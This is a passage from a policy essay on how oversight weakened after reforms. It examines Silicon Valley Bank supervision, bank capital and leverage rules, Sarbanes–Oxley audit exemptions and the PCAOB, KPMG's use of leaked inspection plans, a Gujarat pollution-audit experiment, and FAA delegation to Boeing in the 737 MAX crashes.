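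The rule would therefore not have saved the bank once the run had begun, but it might have made the run less likely. The bank would have been in breach a year before it failed, when its losses were smaller and it had more time to raise capital. It would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter and test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. However, a published shortfall might have frightened depositors in 2022. Long-term Treasury bonds also count as liquid assets under the rule, so the bank could have met the ratio and still lost heavily when interest rates rose.

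The other missing requirements did not address the bank's main risk either. Counting the losses on its available-for-sale securities would have lowered its capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required 7%, and the larger losses, on held-to-maturity securities, would have stayed out of the calculation. The bank would also have passed the second liquidity standard, the net stable funding ratio. An earlier stress test might not have helped much. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that Treasury rates would fall. The bank's own tests might have been more useful, since the earlier rules required it to consider risks specific to its business.

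The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the 2023 review says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. That seems about right, though many opponents of the 2018 law have made stronger claims.

### What supervisors did with the rules they had

Silicon Valley Bank was already breaking one liquidity rule, and supervisors did not enforce it. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress test, so it was not holding the buffer the rules required. Its managers started to arrange more funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions, which made the shortfall look smaller. Supervisors accepted that the problem was "operational". The 2023 reviewers concluded that the shortfall was a violation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

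This weakens the case that the full liquidity ratio would have changed the outcome, because the same supervisors would have enforced it. A single published number is harder to explain away than the result of a private test, but the supervisors could still have given the bank time to improve.

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners also noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. From August 2022 they spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

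Supervisors had paid attention to the bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In Senate testimony, the economist Paul Kupiec argued that nearly all of these concerned the bank's processes and models, and that none dealt with how easily its depositors could leave or what rising rates had done to its securities. Kupiec (2023) called it "shocking" that supervisors missed the effect on its securities, because the bank reported the figures every quarter. Bowman similarly said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve that "more findings do not equal better supervision". Both have a point, although the findings also covered deposit modelling, emergency funding plans and interest-rate risk.

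Supervisors moved slowly, and staff interviewed for the 2023 review repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to produce more evidence before criticising one. Staff inferred this from meetings and their superiors' actions while Randal Quarles was vice chair for supervision, though no written policy required it. In 2021, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an informal enforcement action over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it. As the bank approached $100 billion in assets, they also held back for fear of appearing to "pull forward" the rules for larger banks, according to the review's chapter on supervision (Federal Reserve).

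Oversight also became less strict because supervisory resources shrank, a change that does not appear in the text of the 2018 law. Planned hours of supervision at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervisory staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37%. This left about 29% fewer supervisors per dollar of bank assets, before adjusting for inflation.

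The reviewers said it was hard to judge how much the change of attitude had mattered. They had only seven weeks, already knew that Silicon Valley Bank had failed, and worked under Barr, who wanted tighter rules. Bowman, who favours lighter ones, had been asking for an outside review since 2023. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), she announced in March 2026 that the Federal Reserve had hired a firm to conduct one.

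The firm, Starling Advisory Group, came to a different conclusion about the cause. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) summarises its preliminary findings, which Bowman released in September 2026 without the full report. The firm found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed acting because of a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who had authority to decide. The firm also found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles, who had left the post in October 2021, caused the delay.

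Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of trying to "rewrite history" and objected to Starling's ties to Quarles. Investigators had reportedly struggled to speak with former officials, according to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The two reviews differ less than the politicians do. Both found that staff were afraid to act without overwhelming evidence, but they differ on whether that fear came from the leadership of 2018–2021 or was already there. Quarles's departure does not settle the question, because staff can keep their habits after the person who encouraged them leaves. Starling's finding concerns only the delay in supervision. Even if it is correct, the changes of 2018 and 2019 removed a liquidity requirement that the bank would have failed to meet for a year.

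### The capital proposals of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the bank regulators proposed to increase the capital that large banks must hold. The plan was meant to carry out the last part of Basel III, the international response to the 2008 crisis, and to address the recent bank failures. It would have applied a stricter way of measuring risk to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. It would also have ended the option that let Silicon Valley Bank leave unrealised losses out of its capital, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) explains.

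Banks fought the plan unusually hard and ran television advertisements warning that it would make borrowing more expensive for ordinary families. They argued that the plan went beyond the international agreement and would push lending to firms outside bank regulation. The second argument fits Wall's point about displaced risk, but it also served the banks' interests.

The 2023 plan would have raised capital requirements by an average of 16% for the affected companies, and a reduced version in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, with Bowman now in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, regulators withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed to cut requirements. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*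 gives estimated reductions of up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones.

For one of the largest banks with a $100 billion capital requirement, the 2023 plan might have raised that requirement to as much as $120 billion, since Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) gives 20% as the upper end of the increase. The 2024 version would have required about $109 billion, and the 2026 proposal would require about $95 billion. The 2026 proposal would weaken existing rules, because it would take requirements below their level before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The defeat of the earlier increases did not weaken existing rules, because those increases never took effect. Coffee's cycle of reform and retreat usually begins with a new law, but here the retreat began before regulators had finished the reform.

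Regulators kept one lesson from the failure in their 2026 proposal, which would require regional banks with more than $100 billion in assets to count unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*. The banks would have five years to adjust. Unrealised losses on held-to-maturity securities would still not count.

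The stated reasons for the reductions are to match requirements more closely to risk and to let banks compete again for business, such as mortgages, that has moved elsewhere. The second reason will look sound if banks use the freed capital to make more mortgage loans, but not if they mostly buy back their own shares.

The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish them shortly, and Portfolio reported that it would probably do so by the end of the year. Banks were still asking for small changes. For instance, they objected to holding capital against unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time, because they currently don't have to hold any. Regulators doubted that banks would cancel those lines in a crisis.

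The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the proposals. In November the Federal Reserve asked a judge to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The accusation remains unproven. If true, it would show how banks got access, but not that Bowman changed her mind, since she already thought the 2023 plan was too strict.

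The Federal Reserve is also preparing to adjust many of its dollar thresholds every five years. Banks hope that regulators will tie the triggers for tougher rules to economic growth (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). Raising thresholds this way eases the rules for banks, but it could make an oversight regime last longer. If the $50 billion threshold had risen automatically after 2010, supporters of the 2018 law would have lost their most reasonable argument for raising it.

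### Two reliefs from the leverage rule

Most capital rules require less capital for safer assets. The supplementary leverage ratio is a backstop that compares a large bank's capital with its total exposures, including cash and Treasury bonds, regardless of risk. It protects against mistakes in measuring risk, such as those at Bear Stearns, but it can discourage banks from holding very safe assets.

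That became a problem in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the Treasury market and deposits poured into banks. A bank with $50 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of exposures has a ratio of 5%. If customers deposit $200 billion more and the bank keeps it all at the Federal Reserve, the ratio falls to about 4.2%, although the bank has taken on almost no extra risk. To avoid this, the Federal Reserve let large banking groups exclude Treasury bonds and their deposits at the Federal Reserve from the calculation until 31 March 2021.

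Banks wanted an extension, and prominent senators opposed one. The Federal Reserve let the relief lapse on schedule but said it would consider lasting changes to the ratio. The emergency had subsided by then, which made the decision easier. The expiry date also helped because it put the burden of renewal on supporters of the relief, whereas Romano's sunset clauses would put it on supporters of a strict rule.

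In November 2025, regulators adopted a rule, with no end date, that lowers the extra leverage requirement for the largest banking groups. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that the total ratio required of their deposit-taking subsidiaries is now at most 4%. It was previously 6%, so the leverage requirement for a subsidiary with $1 trillion of exposures fell from $60 billion to at most $40 billion, though other capital rules may require more. Regulators expected the capital required of the parent companies to fall by less than 2%, so most of the capital freed in the subsidiaries would have to stay within the group rather than go to shareholders.

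Much as in 2020, regulators argued that the ratio should not stop banks from trading Treasury bonds. Critics replied that the bank failures of 2023 had shown the value of large capital buffers. The regulators' argument is reasonable, and the Treasury market may need help again in the next crisis. But a permanent reduction also applies when the market is calm, and if it proves to be a mistake, regulators will have to write a new rule to reverse it.

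## Oversight of company audits after Enron

Unlike the Federal Reserve supervisors who oversaw Silicon Valley Bank, a company's auditor has to worry about being replaced, because the company pays for the audit and can hire another firm next year. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but they aren't the auditor's customers.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10m from a client over the coming years, and has a 50% chance of losing the client if it insists on an unwelcome correction. Insisting costs it $5m on average. If signing the misleading accounts carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $50m, signing costs only $2.5m on average. If inspections raised the chance of a scandal to 15%, signing would cost $7.5m, and the auditor would do better to insist. But if the auditor also expected to earn $10m from consulting for the same client, it would risk losing $20m by insisting.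 Insisting would then cost $10m on average, and signing would again be cheaper.

Congress tried to change both sides of this calculation in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and about $27 million from other work for it.

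The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) lists its duties as registering audit firms, setting auditing standards, inspecting firms' work and disciplining offenders. The SEC oversees the board, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The Act also barred auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping and designing accounting systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor and must approve most other work it does for the company, though the company still pays the auditor.

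Section 404 of the Act deals with internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and make it. Under section 404(a), managers must report every year on whether these controls work. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must examine the managers' assessment and issue its own report. Most of the later relief from these requirements concerned the auditor's report.

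### Relief for smaller companies

Regulators measure a listed company's size mainly by its public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) gives the history of section 404(b):

| Year | Decision | Companies relieved of the auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | SEC postpones the duty repeatedly | Public float below $75 million |
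| 2010 | Congress makes the exemption permanent | The same companies |
| 2012 | Congress exempts newly listed companies | Revenue below $1 billion, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC changes its definitions | Revenue below $100 million and public float below $700 million |
| 2026 | SEC proposes to change them again | Public float below $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting |

The SEC planned to apply section 404 to smaller companies from April 2005, but postponed their duties at least seven times, the last time in October 2009, arguing that they might find it harder to prepare. Some delay was reasonable, because the PCAOB replaced its first, expensive standard for these audits in 2007. But the section 404 duty to obtain an auditor's report never took effect for the smallest companies, so nobody found out whether they could have complied.

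The Dodd–Frank Act included the permanent exemption. Coffee's cycle suggests that such relief would come only after public anger had faded, not in the reform law itself. But small companies had public sympathy, and few people blamed them for the 2008 crisis.

Congress exempted companies that are neither "accelerated filers" nor "large accelerated filers" and left the SEC to define both terms. The SEC can therefore widen the exemption by changing its definitions, much as the Federal Reserve loosened Glass–Steagall through its reading of "engaged principally". FreeWritings.law (2018) describes bills that would have exempted low-revenue companies and extended the five-year exemption for new ones to ten years. In 2020 the SEC exempted many low-revenue companies by rule.

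The SEC had been more cautious in 2011, when its staff studied companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million. The staff found strong evidence that the auditor's work made companies' reports more reliable, and recommended against any further exemption. They also found that the cost of compliance had fallen significantly after the 2007 standard. Regulators can therefore sometimes make an overly expensive duty cheaper without applying it to fewer companies.

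### Whether the auditor's report was worth its cost

The case for relief rests mainly on fixed costs. An auditor must do much of the same work at a small company as at a large one, so a $200,000 bill would be 1% of revenue at a company with $20 million in sales but 0.01% at one with $2 billion. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found that smaller firms did pay proportionately more, even under the cheaper standard. They acknowledged that this does not prove the costs exceeded the benefits. A 2010 study by the economist Peter Iliev, cited by the SEC, suggested that the costs did exceed the benefits for small firms.

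Managers' own reports might also achieve much of the benefit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies worth less than $150 million. Once the smallest had to publish a managers' report, their likelihood of material misstatements fell by more than at slightly larger companies, which also needed an auditor's report. However, the larger companies had started earlier, so they may already have made the easy improvements.

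*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. It also estimates that some of these companies failed to report weak controls and did not fix them, which lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. By its estimate, this non-disclosure also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

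The $388 million saved in audit fees is best compared with the $719 million in lost performance alone. The delayed fall in share prices is left out because it mostly moves money between investors, as those who buy before the bad news overpay and those who sell to them gain. This comparison still counts against the exemption, but companies also save on consultants and staff time. If those savings were as large as the fees, the total would be $776 million, slightly more than the lost performance. The estimate of lost performance is also uncertain, because a company with poor controls may do badly for other reasons.

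The savings and losses also fall on different people. Every exempt company saves on fees, but the losses fall on investors in the minority of companies with hidden weaknesses, and those investors don't know in advance which companies those are. An exempt company can still buy the auditor's report to reassure investors, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6% bought it in 2024. Most managers evidently think the report isn't worth its price to them, though they may ignore benefits to outsiders. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained the report, which would at least let investors take its absence into account.

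Later evidence is more favorable to the 2020 exemption and so far supports the SEC's reason for it. The SEC acknowledged that the exemption might lead to weaker controls, but argued that low-revenue companies seldom had to restate their accounts and that investors valued them largely on their prospects. A 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found that far fewer of these companies obtained an auditor's report afterwards, but neither their controls nor their financial reporting got measurably worse.

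The SEC's 2026 proposal would extend the exemption to much larger companies. The exempt category would grow from about 52% of the companies the SEC studied to about 81%, though that 81% accounts for only about 6.5% of the total public float. The SEC expects the whole package, which also reduces other disclosures, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It argues that lower costs will encourage more companies to list, and that analysts and big investors watch the larger of the newly exempt companies.

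The evidence of excessive cost comes mostly from very small companies, so it gives limited support to this proposal. One study in the SEC's release, which examined the earlier postponements, found that among small companies with a median market value of $22 million, those given a longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to those given a shorter one. It found no significant difference among companies with a median value of $509 million. The release also cites research finding that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies.

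Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, told the SEC that the proposal would turn a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent default. He also doubts that Congress's reference to the SEC's definitions gives the agency power to exempt most of the companies Congress meant to regulate. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports that other commenters also disagreed about the $2 billion threshold and the wider exemption. In November 2026, A&O Shearman expected final rules from the SEC's current programme in early 2027 and thought a later administration might reverse some of them (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

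### KPMG and the stolen inspection plans

Large audit firms cannot avoid inspection, but KPMG found a way to weaken it. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits, and it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined for 2013. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. Sweet had copied the board's inspection plans to his own computer before he left.

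The leaks continued, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. Sweet allegedly told his new supervisors which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and they encouraged him to share more. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, kept giving him access to confidential material and later joined KPMG. A third PCAOB employee then allegedly leaked further inspection plans to Holder while seeking a job at the firm.

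KPMG used the stolen information to alter work on audits it had already completed. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The SEC also found that many of the firm's auditors had cheated on internal training exams. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, then the PCAOB's largest penalty against an individual in a settled case.

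Sampling works only if firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, of which 460 are flawed, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 23 flawed ones. If the firm learns which 50 were chosen and repairs those files before the inspection, the inspectors will find no flaws and the firm's published record will improve, even though about 437 flawed audits remain.

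The case also shows that KPMG took inspections seriously enough to steal the plans for them. But the board recruited its inspectors from the profession they inspected, and many could expect to return to it. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs, but in this case the SEC alleged that an official leaked confidential information while looking for a job.

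### The audit board under new leadership

The board has since come under pressure from the SEC, which controls its budget and appoints its members. The SEC removed the chair appointed under Democratic leadership, according to Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog*. In January 2026 it named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY, as chairman and appointed three other new members. His background gives him expertise that an outsider would lack, but on Kwak's theory it may also lead him to share the industry's outlook without any improper motive.

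The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before. It cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The board had suggested a 20% pay cut, as CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports. The board expected its staff to shrink by about 5% during the year, from 864 to 817.

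Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the PCAOB's 2026 budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). He considers the fee that funds the board a tax on public companies. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* says the reduction is not insignificant but is not a major cut. Cutting staff by 5% need not weaken inspections if the board drops work of little value, and lower pay for five board members does not reduce the number of inspectors.

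The changes to the board's work could matter more. It brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. It has also delayed QC 1000, a new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that Logothetis ordered a further consultation on which parts of that standard might be unnecessary. He also wants to reconsider inspections, perhaps with more attention to firms' quality controls and more use of automation.

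Inspecting a firm's quality controls could be an efficient way to find problems that affect hundreds of audits. However, inspectors who rely more on a firm's description of its system and less on individual audit files may miss work that is poor in practice. In August 2026 the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The plan fits Coffee's prediction that investors, a scattered group, lose influence as a scandal recedes.

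That same month, the board published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Supporters of lighter oversight can argue that auditors have improved and need less supervision, while opponents can credit strict inspection for the improvement. If inspections now become less demanding, the number of deficiencies found may fall further even if audits don't get better. To check whether audits had improved, the board would need to re-examine some of them using its old methods.

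### An experiment with auditors' pay

Sarbanes–Oxley subjected auditors to inspections and oversight by independent directors, but companies still paid for their own audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when that payment arrangement changes. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, which required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

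These audits missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors therefore wrongly reported at least 52 of every 100 plants as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors chose numbers that would pass.

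The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. There, the regulator's side assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

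Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. More truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them and punished extreme violations most severely.

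The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses for accuracy. A government that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller effect. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says the researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

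The results do not carry over directly to company audits. A second technician can measure a chimney's emissions and get a similar number, but two honest accountants may disagree about what a loan is worth. A company's auditor also spends years learning its business, and frequent random reassignment would waste some of that knowledge. Audits of AI developers would have the same problem, but a regulator could assign each auditor for several years, so that the auditor learned the business without depending on the developer to renew its contract.

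## Aircraft safety approval delegated to Boeing

In American aviation, many of the people who check aircraft on the government's behalf work for the manufacturer, whereas auditors work for a separate firm, even though the company they audit pays them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of each airliner and certify every new aircraft before an airline can fly it, and it delegates much of this work to Boeing. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress to ask whether the FAA had delegated too much.

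### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

A type certificate confirms that an aircraft's design meets the rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can reliably build to that design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, Boeing's ordinary engineers supply certification data to a separate unit within the company, whose members decide whether the data show compliance. These authorised representatives legally act for the FAA, although Boeing employs them. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate and audits the unit's work.

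The FAA used to appoint most such representatives individually. In 2005 it issued a rule that let it authorise a whole company instead, and the company then chose and supervised its own representatives. The programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, was running by 2009. It was meant to standardise oversight and ease the FAA's workload, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

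Congress went further in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018. The Act required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The FAA had previously been freer to choose what to delegate, but now it needed a reason to take a task back. The first MAX crash happened 24 days after the Act became law. The Act can't have contributed, because the FAA had approved the design in March 2017, but it shows how much confidence lawmakers had in delegation after a long period with few accidents.

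That confidence had a reasonable basis. View from the Wing, a travel blog that favours delegation, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since it takes fewer people to check a design than to produce one. Still, the engineers who design a system usually know most about how it might fail, and if the FAA did all the checking itself, it would have to hire many more people or approve aircraft more slowly. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a similar dilemma in AI: governments lack technical means but risk leaving too much to industry.

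Flying also became very safe under delegation. Between March 2009 and the first MAX crash, accidents on American passenger airlines' jets killed one passenger. In its audit of the MAX's certification, the DOT Office of Inspector General acknowledged the FAA's "excellent safety record". This record shows that a regulator can delegate a great deal without frequent disasters, but not that delegation made flying safer, because better engines, pilot training and air traffic control explain much of the improvement.

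### What the 737 MAX's software did

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

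The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way a day earlier, but the crew on that flight survived because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had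 done so.

### The cost of simulator training

Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million with this customer alone.

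Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the fullest account of what followed, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation. They found that Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind employees of the schedule. Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra, computer-based speed indicator, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

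MCAS threatened the same goal. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan. Investigators found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

### What the FAA did not know

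The investigators found several other important facts that people at Boeing knew and the FAA did not:

| What people at Boeing knew | Since | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator | 2012 | No evidence that anyone told it |
| Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | March 2016 | Officials who approved the pilots' manual did not know until after the first crash |
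| A representative was worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | 2016 | The representative did not tell it |
| The alert that should appear when the two sensors disagree did not work on over 80% of MAX aircraft | August 2017 | Boeing did not acknowledge this until after the first crash |

The simulator result was alarming because the test pilot called the outcome "catastrophic", and federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the result. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents that contained it. The investigators accepted that not every such failure to disclose information broke the FAA's rules, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with those rules.

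Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The investigators could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two steps.

Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA made some important decisions itself. It delegated judgements about whether systems and designs met its requirements, but it decided how much training pilots needed and approved the change to their manual. It also let Boeing leave a modern system for displaying and ranking cockpit warnings out of the MAX, accepting the argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

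### Expertise, independence and information

The FAA's lack of expertise explains relatively little of what went wrong with MCAS. An FAA engineer could have seen the danger of relying on one sensor, or of a test pilot taking 10 seconds to respond when Boeing assumed four, without knowing as much about aerodynamics as Boeing did. The lack of expertise had more of an indirect effect, because the FAA's small staff was a reason to delegate and made it harder to ask Boeing enough questions.

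Lack of independence mattered more. Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are uncertain, since people with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey and frightened people less likely. But the survey was Boeing's own, and even half that level of pressure would be troubling among people who act for the government. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could face similar pressure.

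The FAA's own staff were not fully independent either. In a draft survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Concern about the FAA's independence was bipartisan. A separate investigation under the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA tests of pilots' reactions during the agency's review of the grounded MAX.

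The House investigators blamed regulatory capture. They had strong evidence that Boeing withheld information for commercial reasons. It is harder to show that FAA managers served Boeing's interest at the public's expense, because a manager can sincerely disagree with the agency's engineers about a safety risk.

The most immediate problem was that information did not reach the people who needed it, either between Boeing and the FAA or within each organisation. One of Boeing's representatives asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS malfunction, and another raised the danger again after a test flight in 2016. Boeing colleagues discounted the second warning, and it never reached the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test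 pilot had taken so long to respond. At the FAA, the offices responsible for different parts of the certification communicated poorly with each other.

Delegation probably worsened the FAA's lack of information. At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 contained the simulator result, so FAA engineers might have found it if they had done the checking themselves. But requiring Boeing to disclose such results could have given the FAA the same information without ending delegation.

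### The reform law of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individuals a company chooses as representatives, as it did before the 2005 rule took effect, and prohibits manufacturers from interfering with representatives' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

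Congress soon relaxed one part of the Act, which required any new airliner approved after December 2022 to have a modern cockpit warning system. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes. Boeing argued, reasonably, that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits, but the exemption also spared it an expensive redesign.

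The FAA was also slow to enforce the new protection against interference. It issued instructions to companies in September 2022, but Boeing did not publish an approved manual that followed them until June 2023. Boeing then began reporting allegations of undue pressure within seven days, rather than almost six months, but it often left out details the FAA needed. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations and found that the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. Waiting over a year for an answer gives representatives little reason to report pressure again.

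### The door panel

After the crashes, the FAA took back part of the authority it had delegated to Boeing. From November 2019, only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in February 2022 the FAA extended this restriction to the 787 because of production defects. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links Boeing's loss of this authority to a 2024 accident, but the FAA had already withdrawn it by then.

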